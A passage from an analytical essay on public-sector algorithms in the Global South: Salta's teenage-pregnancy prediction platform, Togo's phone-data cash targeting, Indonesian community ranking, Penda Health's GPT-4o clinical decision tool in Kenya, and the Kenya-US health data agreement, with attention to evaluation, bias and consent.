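LIAA's second objection would apply even to a clean test. The survey recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, while the ministry wanted to know whether she would be. A model trained on such answers learns to recognise the circumstances of girls who have already been pregnant, and some of those circumstances may result from the pregnancy, such as a house made more crowded by the baby. The survey also began only in 2016, so nobody could have checked a forecast of five or six years by April 2018.

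The laboratory also doubted the answers, because people often conceal a teenage pregnancy. Abortion was illegal in most circumstances, so a girl who had ended a pregnancy had good reason to hide it. The model would then have counted her as never having been pregnant.

According to Pedace and colleagues, the ministry replied that LIAA had examined an older model and that the current one was tested on independent data. It said the data were suitable because it regularly retrained the model, and it denied any bias, saying that it worked only with vulnerable populations. The first point may be true, and would answer the first objection, but the ministry published nothing that would let anyone check. The last point does not address the criticism, because girls in poor neighbourhoods also conceal pregnancies. The engineer's account of the method later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived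 copy survives.

Even if the 86 per cent figure had been valid, it would not have meant what Urtubey said. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 girls will become pregnant, and that the model correctly classifies 86 per cent of them and 86 per cent of the rest. It will flag 43 of the 50, but also 133 of the other 950. A flagged girl would then have roughly a one in four chance of becoming pregnant, which is a reason to offer her some help but is far from predestination.

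### What happened to the recommendations and the girls

The World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, reviewed the system in 2018 and interviewed ministry officials. It recommended that the ministry publish a technical report, document the system's effects, and explain how the model was supposed to relate to the causes of teenage pregnancy. The ministry did none of this, according to Hagerty and colleagues.

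It was also never clear what would happen to a girl on the list. The algorithm only sent names and probabilities to the ministry. When an interviewer asked what followed, the official in charge spoke of "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When asked directly about sex education and contraceptives, he said his team passed the results to the relevant departments. The lack of a clear plan was serious because Salta's schools did not provide comprehensive sex education until 2018, although a national law required it. The province could have taught every teenager about contraception without predicting which girls would become pregnant.

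Peña and Varon report that the platform stayed in use after the critique and spread to the Argentine provinces of La Rioja, Tierra del Fuego and Chaco, and to La Guajira in Colombia. Salta stopped using it after the 2019 elections brought a change of government. The new administration cancelled several programmes and reduced the ministry to a secretariat, and Balmaceda and colleagues do not think activists' criticism contributed much to the platform's end there. The province never published evidence that the system had prevented a pregnancy. It may have helped a girl who needed a doctor by leading officials to her, but she may equally have dreaded their visit.

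### How foreign the system was

Microsoft supplied the technology, and the data was stored on a server outside Argentina. Officials said that this complied with the law. *No solo IA en gobiernos provinciales de Argentina* (2026), a survey by the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, found that private companies were involved in practically all the provincial AI projects it covered.

But Argentines made most of the important decisions. The ministry chose to predict pregnancy and could see all the data, while each charity could see only what it had collected. Two of the charities were CONIN, an Argentine foundation that works on child malnutrition, and Techo, a housing charity founded in Chile. El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* lists both as partners in the pilot, along with Microsoft and UNICEF.

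The girls would have been in almost the same position if a software firm from Córdoba had taken Microsoft's place. The case therefore does not fit Birhane's thesis of algorithmic colonisation by Western companies well, although Kwet could fairly cite the server as counter-evidence. Beyond the software, Microsoft's main contribution may have been its reputation. Urtubey boasted of working with a world-famous company, and Balmaceda and colleagues argue that Microsoft's name made an old conservative view of women's bodies look modern.

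Microsoft and CONIN had already worked together on a public-health system, with a grant from Microsoft. A 2016 promotional video features Marta, whose son Bryan has Down's syndrome and kidney disease. The narrator says, evidently as a selling point, that Marta never asked CONIN for help and that Microsoft's software analysed her son's data and produced an alert. Pablo Abeleira says in the same video that the system allows the government to work with priests, police, teachers and tribal leaders. Hagerty and colleagues could not establish whether this system was connected to the pregnancy platform, so the video is better evidence of the partners' attitudes than of what happened to the surveyed girls.

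The province is an outside power in Wichí territory, so a system run by the province was foreign to Wichí girls. For the other girls, the system was local in that their own elected government ran it, but most of them were too young to vote.

### An older way of managing mothers

Hagerty and colleagues argue that the platform, which its promoters described as innovative, continued an Argentine tradition called *puericultura*. The Paris physician Adolphe Pinard popularised this theory of child-rearing, and Argentine doctors took it up in the early twentieth century. It was a branch of eugenics, the movement to improve a population by controlling who has children and how. Eugenicists in Germany and the United States stressed heredity and promoted sterilisation, but those in Argentina believed that children inherit traits their parents acquire in life, so they tried to improve the nation by supervising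 mothers.

From the late nineteenth century, social workers searched crowded tenements for signs of disease, and doctors examined wet nurses in case they infected wealthy families. In 1934 reformers proposed "eugenic fertility records" that would list a woman's race, colour and religion. Argentina's leaders had long worried that the country was empty. The nineteenth-century politician Juan Bautista Alberdi declared that to govern is to populate, meaning with Europeans. Meanwhile, the army was killing or driving out Indigenous people.

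The link to Salta is CONIN's founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino. He borrowed Alberdi's phrase as the title of a book on sex education, and in July 2018 he told the Senate that abortion was wrong partly because Argentina was "dangerously empty". He has also said the country needs "people of quality". A sociologist who studied one of CONIN's centres found that the centre blamed mothers for their children's malnutrition and saw its work as a civilising mission.

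The platform does resemble the puericulturists' work, in that agents entered poor homes, questioned families, opened a file on each girl and left the men out. But the evidence for continuity is incomplete, as Hagerty and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They do not know how far Albino was personally involved, or whether the territorial agents worked for CONIN. The difference in aims also complicates the comparison, since the puericulturists wanted more births and the platform was meant to prevent some. The best reply is probably that the puericulturists cared about the quality of the population as well as its size, and that both projects treated a poor girl's body as the state's business. Even so, a ministry with no interest in eugenics might have built a similar platform, because poor families already deal with welfare offices and are easy to survey.

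Peña and Varon suggest a more immediate motive. They argue that if the state can foresee pregnancies among the poor, opponents of abortion have a perfect excuse to call legalisation unnecessary. Urtubey's timing supports the idea that he used the system this way, but their argument is less convincing as an explanation of why the province built it, because the survey began two years before the hearings.

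### How typical Salta is

Salta's system is unusual because outsiders examined it. LIAA's critique is one of fewer than twenty published audits and assessments that Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted across the Global South. That count depends a good deal on definitions. It includes light assessments that Eticas itself made of thirteen systems in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency. GobLab, a Chilean university group, has reviewed more than a dozen public models and published summaries, and counting each one would probably bring the total well past twenty. Some of the 234 algorithms known in Latin America's public sector may also no longer be in use. These caveats don't much change the general picture that outside scrutiny is rare. The two auditors found no full published audit by an outside body for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

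Outside examiners have usually needed some luck to get access to these systems. LIAA had the engineer's post. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups sued over a facial recognition system that the city could legally use only to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but never got access. Systems that become public in these ways may well be worse than average, so it would be rash to assume that the other algorithms are as bad as Salta's, and for most of them there is no evidence either way.

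### Inside a national child-welfare model

Eticas's audit of the national child-welfare model in 2019 and 2020 shows what someone with access to a system can find. The government developed that model with an academic centre on another continent, and an international institution paid for it, so in one respect it was more foreign than Salta's.

The model would flag 5,000 of 100,000 children. About 220 of those flagged, or one in 23, would be true cases, meaning children whom the authorities later separated from their families. A random list of 5,000 children would contain only 15 true cases, so the model is far better than chance, but it is still poor evidence about any one child. A caseworker also cannot safely ignore the children who are not flagged. Their risk is about 1 in 1,200, compared with 1 in 333 for all children, and that is hardly negligible when the harm is so serious.

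The model's "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.94 does not depend on how rare separation is, but the reliability of an alert does. If 3 children in 100 were separated instead of 3 in 1,000, and the model caught the same share of true cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other children, about 32 per cent of the flagged children would be true cases. The AUC would still be 0.94, so a caseworker told that the model was "94 per cent accurate" could not tell from that figure which of these situations she was in.

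The auditors also found that the model predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others, by a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78, although the developers had removed Indigenous status from it. Removing it could not achieve much, because other variables carry some of the same information. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, so if Indigenous families are poorer and live in poorer places, their children will get higher scores even though the model has no record of who is Indigenous. A child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

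A higher score may be accurate, because Indigenous children may face more hardship. But the model predicts separation, so if officials have been quicker to separate Indigenous families in the past, it will reproduce that pattern in its risk scores. Nobody can tell from the model's data which explanation is right, because the developers removed the variable for Indigenous status. The auditors recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status to check the model, while keeping both out of the score. This is statistically sensible, but it means the state keeps another list of Indigenous children, and the auditors do not suggest asking Indigenous communities about it.

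### Making funders require evaluation

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that funders of such systems should make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development, an estimated 350 to 600 million dollars a year, and as far as they know, none of these institutions requires this. They want project budgets to cover evaluation, and evaluators to examine the effects on people as well as the model. They also want the contract to guarantee, before anyone knows the results, that the evaluation will be published.

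Their best evidence comes from medicine, where journal editors began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance. Among large publicly funded heart trials, 57 per cent reported positive results before registration became mandatory, but only 8 per cent did afterwards. Other things about the trials may have changed in those years, but a fall that large suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise.

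The proposal deserves some suspicion, because Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. The two also report faults in every system they examined, which could mean that all the systems were flawed or that paid auditors always find faults. But LIAA, a university laboratory, also found basic errors in the Salta system.

The history of the child-welfare model suggests that the publication clause is the most important part. The institution that had funded the model prompted an audit and secured broad access to the data, but the report never came out. In Salta, a funder's conditions might have had less effect, because the province controlled the project and could have paid for it without Microsoft's grants. An audit would probably have caught the faulty test, but it would not have given the girls a say, and a corrected model could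 have ranked them more accurately without their knowledge.

Better accuracy also would not have shown that being on the list helped a girl. To find that out, the province would have had to offer specific help, such as contraception and a confidential nurse, in some neighbourhoods before others, and compare pregnancies between them. Researchers in Togo have tested a system for targeting cash aid much more thoroughly than anyone tested Salta's, and, unlike in Salta, they knew what the people it selected would receive.

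## Choosing who receives cash aid in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, went into lockdown in spring 2020, and many Togolese had to stop working. On 8 April the government launched Novissi, a program named after the Ewe word for solidarity, which sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones. It first paid informal workers, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers, around the capital, Lomé. Later that year the government worked with GiveDirectly, an American cash-aid charity, and researchers at American universities to find poor people in rural areas so that the program could reach them too.

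The result is a strong argument for externally built AI. The people the system selected received money in an emergency, and the researchers published how often it was wrong.

The government had little information for choosing recipients. Its last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth, and it had no social registry (a list of households and their living conditions). The rural programme could pay only 29 per cent of the people who registered in the areas it covered.

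### From satellite image to payment

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they helped to build, which worked in six steps.

1. A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries used satellite images to estimate the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The researchers averaged the squares within each canton, the smallest administrative unit, and the government opened the programme to the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons.
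2. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute surveyed 8,915 people by phone, most of them in those cantons. Measuring what a household consumes takes too long for a phone call, so interviewers asked about possessions and family members, and a formula turned the answers into an estimate of daily consumption. Economists call this a proxy means test. These estimates were the target that the model learned to predict.
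3. The two phone companies supplied records of who called or texted whom, when, and through which mast, along with data use and mobile-money transactions. The records did not include what anyone said. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and calculated up to 1,042 features for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the share of calls made in each district.
4. Boosted decision trees, the method Salta used, learned which features went with low consumption. The researchers then ran the model on every subscriber in the country, giving each a predicted consumption in dollars a day.
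5. The budget set the cut-off at the poorest 29 per cent, which meant people living on less than about $1.18 a day.
6. To apply, a person dialled a code on any mobile phone, answered five questions and gave a voter number. Successful applicants received five monthly payments by phone, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

### How many of the poorest it reached

Aiken and colleagues compared this system with simpler methods for the actual rural programme and a hypothetical national one. They tested the model only on people whose data it had not been trained on. The test that outsiders examined in Salta lacked this precaution. The table shows how many of every 100 people in the poorest 29 per cent each method would reach.

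| Method | Rural programme | Imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47 | 50 |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) first | 39 | 45 |
| Poorest cantons first | 33 | 48 |
| Farm workers first | 41 | 52 |
| Lottery | 30 | 29 |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | not tested | 63 |

In the rural programme, the phone system failed to select 53 per cent of the people who qualified for help. This exclusion error rate would have been 61 and 67 per cent under the two geographic methods the government was considering. Aiken and colleagues report that the phone system reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 per cent, but the 4 per cent figure comes from the hypothetical national programme. In the rural programme, the reduction was 13 to 21 per cent.

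GiveDirectly says that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid as a result. Since the budget was fixed, it would be more accurate to say that the money went to that many more of the poorest people and to correspondingly fewer people who were less poor.

In the national simulation, the phone system's exclusion errors were 9 to 35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a registry. This is a reason for Togo to build a registry before the next crisis. It is not a criticism of the government's response, because Togo could not have built one in the middle of a pandemic.

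The figures have two weaknesses. The rural test measured poverty with the proxy means test, which explains only about half of the variation in household consumption, so it shows how well the system matched a formula rather than how well it found hungry people. The model also becomes less accurate as its data age. With data about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly among the poorest fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That removes most of the advantage over geographic methods, so a government that bought such a model would need to keep repeating the survey.

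### People the system could not see

In a national survey from 2018 and 2019, half the people in rural Togo owned a phone, but the rate was 71 per cent among men and only 33 per cent among women. People without phones also tended to need the money most. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did.

Aiken and colleagues found that the system did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, or disadvantage any ethnic group to a significant extent. But they tested this only on households with an active phone number, so a woman without a phone could not be counted as wrongly excluded. She could have applied on a borrowed phone, but only with her own SIM card that had a history of calls. More than a quarter of the SIM cards registered in the first two months had no such history.

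Most people never reached the stage where the model selected recipients. Of every 100 registered voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to apply and 29 succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model selected 61 per cent of the poorest people who completed an application. If the poorest applied at the same rate as everyone else, about 18 in 100 of them received money. The geographic methods would have missed the same people at the application stage, because Novissi paid only by phone. Paying by phone was reasonable during an epidemic, but it affected who received aid more than the choice of algorithm did.

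### Whether the money helped

The researchers also ran a randomised trial. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in its summary *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact* that 27,673 eligible people received their first payment immediately, while the other 21,410 received a lump sum later and did not know beforehand that it was coming. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) found in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* that the payments improved people's food security, mental health and sense of their own economic position.

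This is a test of the cash rather than the algorithm, and the same money would presumably have helped people chosen by lottery too. But it does show whether being selected helped people, which Salta's government never tried to find out. Phone records had helped to find poor people, but when the researchers tried to detect the aid's benefits from those records alone, they could not, and they still had to ask people to learn whether it had worked.

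Later work has made it clearer when phone records are worth using to choose recipients. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21 per cent of households in part of southern Bangladesh. A proxy means test found 52 per cent of them, phone records 32 per cent, and meetings of local people 26 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent that a lottery would have found.

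However, phone records are cheap, and the money a programme saves on surveys can go to recipients. For Togo's rural programme, the researchers estimate that phone targeting achieved 68 per cent of the benefit of perfect targeting, counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer household. A proxy means test would have achieved 66 per cent. The gap should probably be wider, because the survey cost in this calculation works out at $1.25 per household, the Bangladeshi price, while the paper gives Togo's as $4. But the Togolese data leave out households without a phone, which makes phone targeting look better than it was.

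Governments and charities have since adapted the approach elsewhere. In a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, it cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*.

### What people in Togo agreed to

The state agreed to all of this and set the programme's goals. The researchers obtained individual consent from people in the phone survey before linking their answers to their phone records. Aiken and colleagues do not report asking the country's other subscribers for consent, although the model scored them too. Field teams spoke to community leaders to advertise the programme rather than to ask permission for it.

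An emergency excuses some of this. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, note that international law lets states set aside informed consent in a crisis if doing so is necessary and proportionate. Using the records of people who applied for money probably meets that standard. Scoring everyone else is harder to defend, because only applicants could receive anything, and the registration menu was an obvious place to ask for permission. (Scoring people in advance did mean that applicants got an answer immediately.)

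The Bangladesh study shows that asking for consent is feasible. The researchers obtained consent from the surveyed households before using their phone records, and phone company staff did the calculations so that the researchers never saw the raw data. Only about 2 per cent of households refused or gave no phone number. Those that agreed may have hoped for aid, since GiveDirectly used the same census to register possible recipients.

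Rejected applicants in Togo received a text message saying they were not eligible at that time. Aiken and colleagues describe no way to contest a score, and an applicant would probably have struggled to argue against one, because she could show an official her leaking roof but not that her night-time calls were a poor guide to her income.

Kahn and colleagues later asked 32 people in three Togolese villages about privacy. Most of them worried less about the government than about their neighbours and spouses. Interviewees associated being known as poor with shame, and feared that if others knew they had money, it could lead to envy, witchcraft or a husband spending it on drink. One woman had told only her brother-in-law that her family had once gone three days without food, but she would not have minded the government knowing. A man said that officials "can't envy me". All 13 people who discussed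 specific uses of phone records approved of using them to direct cash to the poorest if the results were accurate. Many doubted that they would be, and one woman pointed out that the money in a person's mobile account may belong to someone else.

This is some of the best evidence available of what people affected by such a system think of it, and it challenges critics who assume that they would object to state surveillance. But the evidence is limited, because two of the researchers had helped to build the system, village committees helped to recruit participants, and many participants at first mistook the interviewers for Novissi staff. The interviews also often took place in public, where criticising the government may be unwise.

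One man of 60 did object, saying that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide". He had some reason to worry. The *Togo Digital Rights and Inclusion 2021 Report* (2022), by the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, describes internet blackouts and increasing attacks on human rights defenders. It also says that the handling of personal data during the pandemic violated people's legal rights to see and correct their data and to object to its use, though this complaint is about pandemic data in general.

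### Letting villagers rank their own poor

Nobody in the Togolese programme asked villagers who among them was poor, or what "poor" should mean, but researchers did in an earlier experiment in Indonesia. For *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the Indonesian government in 640 villages or neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The poorest households in each, up to a quota set by the government, would receive a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage.

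The researchers randomly assigned each place to one of three methods. In the first group, officials went door to door recording 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof, and used a proxy means test to pick the recipients. In the second, residents held a meeting where a facilitator hung a string across the room to represent the range from richest to poorest, and the residents decided where on it to put a card for each household. In the third, residents held the same meeting, but officials then applied the proxy means test to the households at the poor end to make the final choice.

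The government defined poverty as consumption below about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that definition, the formula wrongly included or excluded 30 per cent of households, and the meetings about 33 per cent. The difference came mostly from households near the poverty line. The meetings did at least as well at finding the very poorest, and simulations of a larger programme showed no significant difference in how much each method would reduce poverty.

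The difference in acceptance was much larger. Places that held meetings had 60 per cent fewer complaints than those that used the formula, and their leaders were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. Residents were much less satisfied when officials made the final choice after the meeting, and accuracy was no better. Consulting people and then overruling them with a formula seems to have lost much of the goodwill the meetings created.

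To test whether local leaders would favour their friends at such meetings, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to leaders. The error rate stayed the same, and leaders' relatives were less likely to get on the list than under the formula. But $3 gives people little reason to cheat, and a programme that paid for a year might tempt more of them.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that the residents mostly had a different idea of poverty, not worse information. The residents knew things about consumption that the formula missed, but they also considered a household's ability to earn. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. If a widow who consumes slightly more than $2 a day receives the payment, the government counts it as an error, but her neighbours do not. Part of the 3-point gap is therefore a disagreement about who deserves help,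 which more accurate data would not settle. The same applies in Togo, where the researchers decided what the model would count as need when they chose its target.

Local values do not explain every difference, however, because communities are sometimes wrong about who is poor. The meetings in Bangladesh also favoured widows and widowers, but they did little better than a lottery at finding households with low consumption. They matched people's own views of their wealth only slightly better, so a different idea of poverty does not explain most of the weak result.

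Public meetings could also have hurt some of the Togolese villagers whom Kahn and colleagues interviewed. In Indonesia, neighbours debated each household's poverty aloud, and staff posted the list of recipients in places such as food stalls and mosques. A woman who hid her family's hunger from the village might well prefer to have a distant computer assess her need. In Bangladesh, the researchers also asked people in private to rate their neighbours' wealth, and the ratings identified 31% of the poorest households, about as many as phone records did. However, no money depended on the answers, so nobody had a reason to lie.

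## American AI and patient data in Kenya's health system

In 2025 a network of Kenyan clinics used an American AI model to check its clinicians' notes, and Kenya's government promised health data to the United States as part of an aid agreement. Patients had little say in either decision. The clinics could have chosen another model or none, but the government had less freedom to refuse because it was negotiating with a donor whose money helped keep many of its citizens alive.

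### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income areas. Its patients usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda built to catch these clinicians' mistakes.

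The tool runs inside the electronic record that clinicians fill in during a visit. When a clinician finishes a section, such as the symptoms or the prescription, and clicks elsewhere, the system sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It also sends Penda's instructions, which summarise treatment guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give examples of entries that should get each kind of response. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

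Green shows only a tick. Yellow shows a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious risk, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, though she can keep her original decision. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to withdraw an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda used some trial and error to decide when the tool should interrupt clinicians. The 2024 version gave advice only when asked, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The 2025 version at first raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda relaxed that rule, though it kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Penda could do this by rewriting the model's instructions, without asking OpenAI to change the model itself. The people being interrupted had some control over the interruptions, as do the Brazilian medical teams that negotiate Robot Laura's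 thresholds.

### Better notes, uncertain benefits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

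In the main seven weeks of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Visits with a diagnostic error fell from roughly 35 to 29 in every 100, and visits with a treatment error from roughly 57 to 49. These are large improvements for software, but the doctors still found fault with the treatment in about half the visits.

The doctors who reviewed the visits also often disagreed with each other. Agreement between pairs of doctors on whether a visit contained a diagnostic or treatment error was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They judged only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may have been in record-keeping. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said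 they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis, and most of the other researchers worked for Penda. The researchers were fairly open about the awkward finding that the software did little by itself. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how they ranked on resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 per cent among those who could not. A clinic that installed AI Consult without the coaching might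 get much less from it.

A stricter test, a randomised trial at all 16 clinics, followed almost immediately. It ran between April and July 2025 with 103 clinicians and about 9,700 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back still ill, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

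Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. But the groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool may therefore have prevented a few failures in every thousand visits, or none. The researchers had optimistically designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

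The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71 per cent higher when the clinician had the tool. This seems weaker evidence of better care than Agweyu and colleagues suggest, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the quality of the notes partly reflects how well GPT-4o writes. The trial found no clear change in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure, or whether they sent malnourished children to a nutritionist, although some of these groups were small.

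The trial could also have missed rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. One case is weak evidence about the average visit, but the trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The tool also appears fairly safe. The Kenyan doctors rated 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

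### Who chose the tool, and what patients knew

Penda's managers decided to adopt AI Consult after their own review of 100 cases from the 2024 version found no unsafe advice. According to Agweyu and colleagues, they picked OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered them free computing credits and technical help. The clinicians were never asked to vote on the tool, but they tested it, and their complaints led to changes. Of the 57 clinicians with access, 36 answered an anonymous survey, and all 36 said the tool improved their care. Some also asked for a closer match with Kenyan guidelines, and one complained that it kept changing its approach. This is good evidence for Táíwò's view that Africans can judge a foreign tool on its merits. However, Penda was ranking these clinicians on how they responded to the tool's alerts, and the least enthusiastic may not have answered the survey.

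Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and an ethics committee all approved the 2025 study. These approvals covered the research more than the product. When the trial began, the country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its authority.

Patients in the 2025 study had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on their data once Penda has removed names and other identifiers. The ethics committee decided that this consent was enough. Korom and colleagues do not report telling patients that an AI model would read their notes. No patients asked to withdraw, but that is weak evidence that they accepted the study if few knew about it.

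The tool also ran for clinicians in the comparison group, with its output hidden from them, so that Penda could see what it would have advised. The model therefore processed notes from those visits too. One young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. This is an uncomfortable way to collect evidence, although Penda could not have known in advance that the alerts would be right, and without the study the clinician would have had no tool.

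The randomised trial had a better consent process. Before the consultation, research assistants asked patients for written permission and told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians. Only 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients declined, so asking was practical. But neither study describes a way for a patient to see the same clinician with the tool switched off, so refusing did more to protect her data from the researchers than to give her control over her treatment.

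### The agreement Kenya signed

Kenya and the United States signed a health agreement, the *Cooperation Framework* (2025), on 4 December 2025. It was the first in a series of agreements that the Trump administration negotiated with poorer countries after dismantling USAID, the American aid agency. The United States promised about $1.6 billion over five years. The accompanying data-sharing agreement lasts seven years, as Spillebeen (2026) points out in *Datakolonialisme*, so Kenya could still have to share data after the American funding ends.

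Kenya agreed to share less than the United States had wanted. According to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*, the government said it would provide data on request if Kenyan regulators approved and the data concerned work that the United States supported. It did not sign a specimen-sharing agreement. The American template had included 25 years of access to specimen data, which companies can use to develop vaccines. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* explains that Kenya's data protection and digital health laws also apply.

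American officials have described the safeguards in two ways. Semafor reported that the embassy in Nairobi said it would see aggregated data, while The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reported that the envoy Carla Benini said in November 2026 that patient data were anonymised. An aggregated table might show that a clinic treated 240 people for HIV last month, whereas an anonymised file could have a row for each of those people with the name removed. The row for a 61-year-old woman in a small village might still identify her. Even the table could cause group harm if outsiders began to treat everyone from a district with a high HIV rate as a risk.

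Kenya's agreement with the United States is not an AI project, but medical AI needs patient records. ProPublica's *“Digital Colonialism”* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that experts found the American agreements across Africa vague and lacking the standard wording to prevent commercial use of data without consent. According to People Daily, the data are for implementation under the Kenyan text. That would seem to exclude training a company's model, but someone in Kenya would need the power to check how the data are used.

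### In the Kenyan courts

The Consumers Federation of Kenya sued within a week. On 11 December Justice Bahati Mwamuye of the High Court suspended the framework "insofar as it provides for" the transfer of medical, epidemiological or sensitive personal data, as Nation reported. Okiya Omtatah, a senator and veteran litigant, brought a separate case. JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) summarises the objections, which included the risk to privacy and the lack of public participation or parliamentary approval. People were arguing about the agreement before the government had published it. President William Ruto called the criticism misinformation and said that officials had checked the text against Kenyan law.

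On 19 December the High Court issued further orders blocking the whole framework. The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal lifted those orders on 12 May 2026. It gave its reasons in October, according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). The government had argued that the suspension threatened programmes serving some 1.4 million Kenyans, and the judges agreed that patients who lost treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria might die. They did not rule on whether the agreement was constitutional.

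The consumer federation had also claimed irreversible harm on its side, with some reason, since nobody can recall data once another government has copied them. If the Court of Appeal had to choose between risking a breach of privacy and risking a death, it was surely right to worry more about the death. But patients' treatment does not medically require sending their data to Washington, and the order of 11 December had stopped only the data transfers, leaving the rest of the programme alone. The United States might have withheld the money in response, but the threat to patients would then have come from the donor's conditions rather than from the court.

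It is unclear whether that first order still applies. The appeal concerned the orders of 19 December, and the judges noted only that a court seemed to have issued others in a parallel case. Meanwhile, the two governments launched the programme in June, according to Africanews' *Despite outrage, Kenya and U.S. launch $1.6 billion health programme* (2026). Kenya's Cabinet approval was announced at the end of that month, almost seven months after the signing. The privacy case was continuing in late November.

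The complaint about public participation may yet succeed. On 26 November 2026, ABC News' *US-backed Ebola quarantine center violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026) reported that the High Court had faulted the government for allowing the centre without consulting the public. That ruling concerned a building rather than a data agreement, but the same court had already enforced the law on biometric data in the Worldcoin case. In *The Kenya–US Health Framework*, KELIN, a Kenyan health rights group, calls for oversight bodies that include communities and counties, which would be more lasting than a consultation.

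Nelson Amenya, an activist and leading opponent of the agreement, told Spillebeen that when the plans became public, many people stopped giving information to the community health workers who collect it door to door. He offered no figures. If he is right, the agreement damaged the disease surveillance it was meant to strengthen.

### How Zambia and Zimbabwe responded

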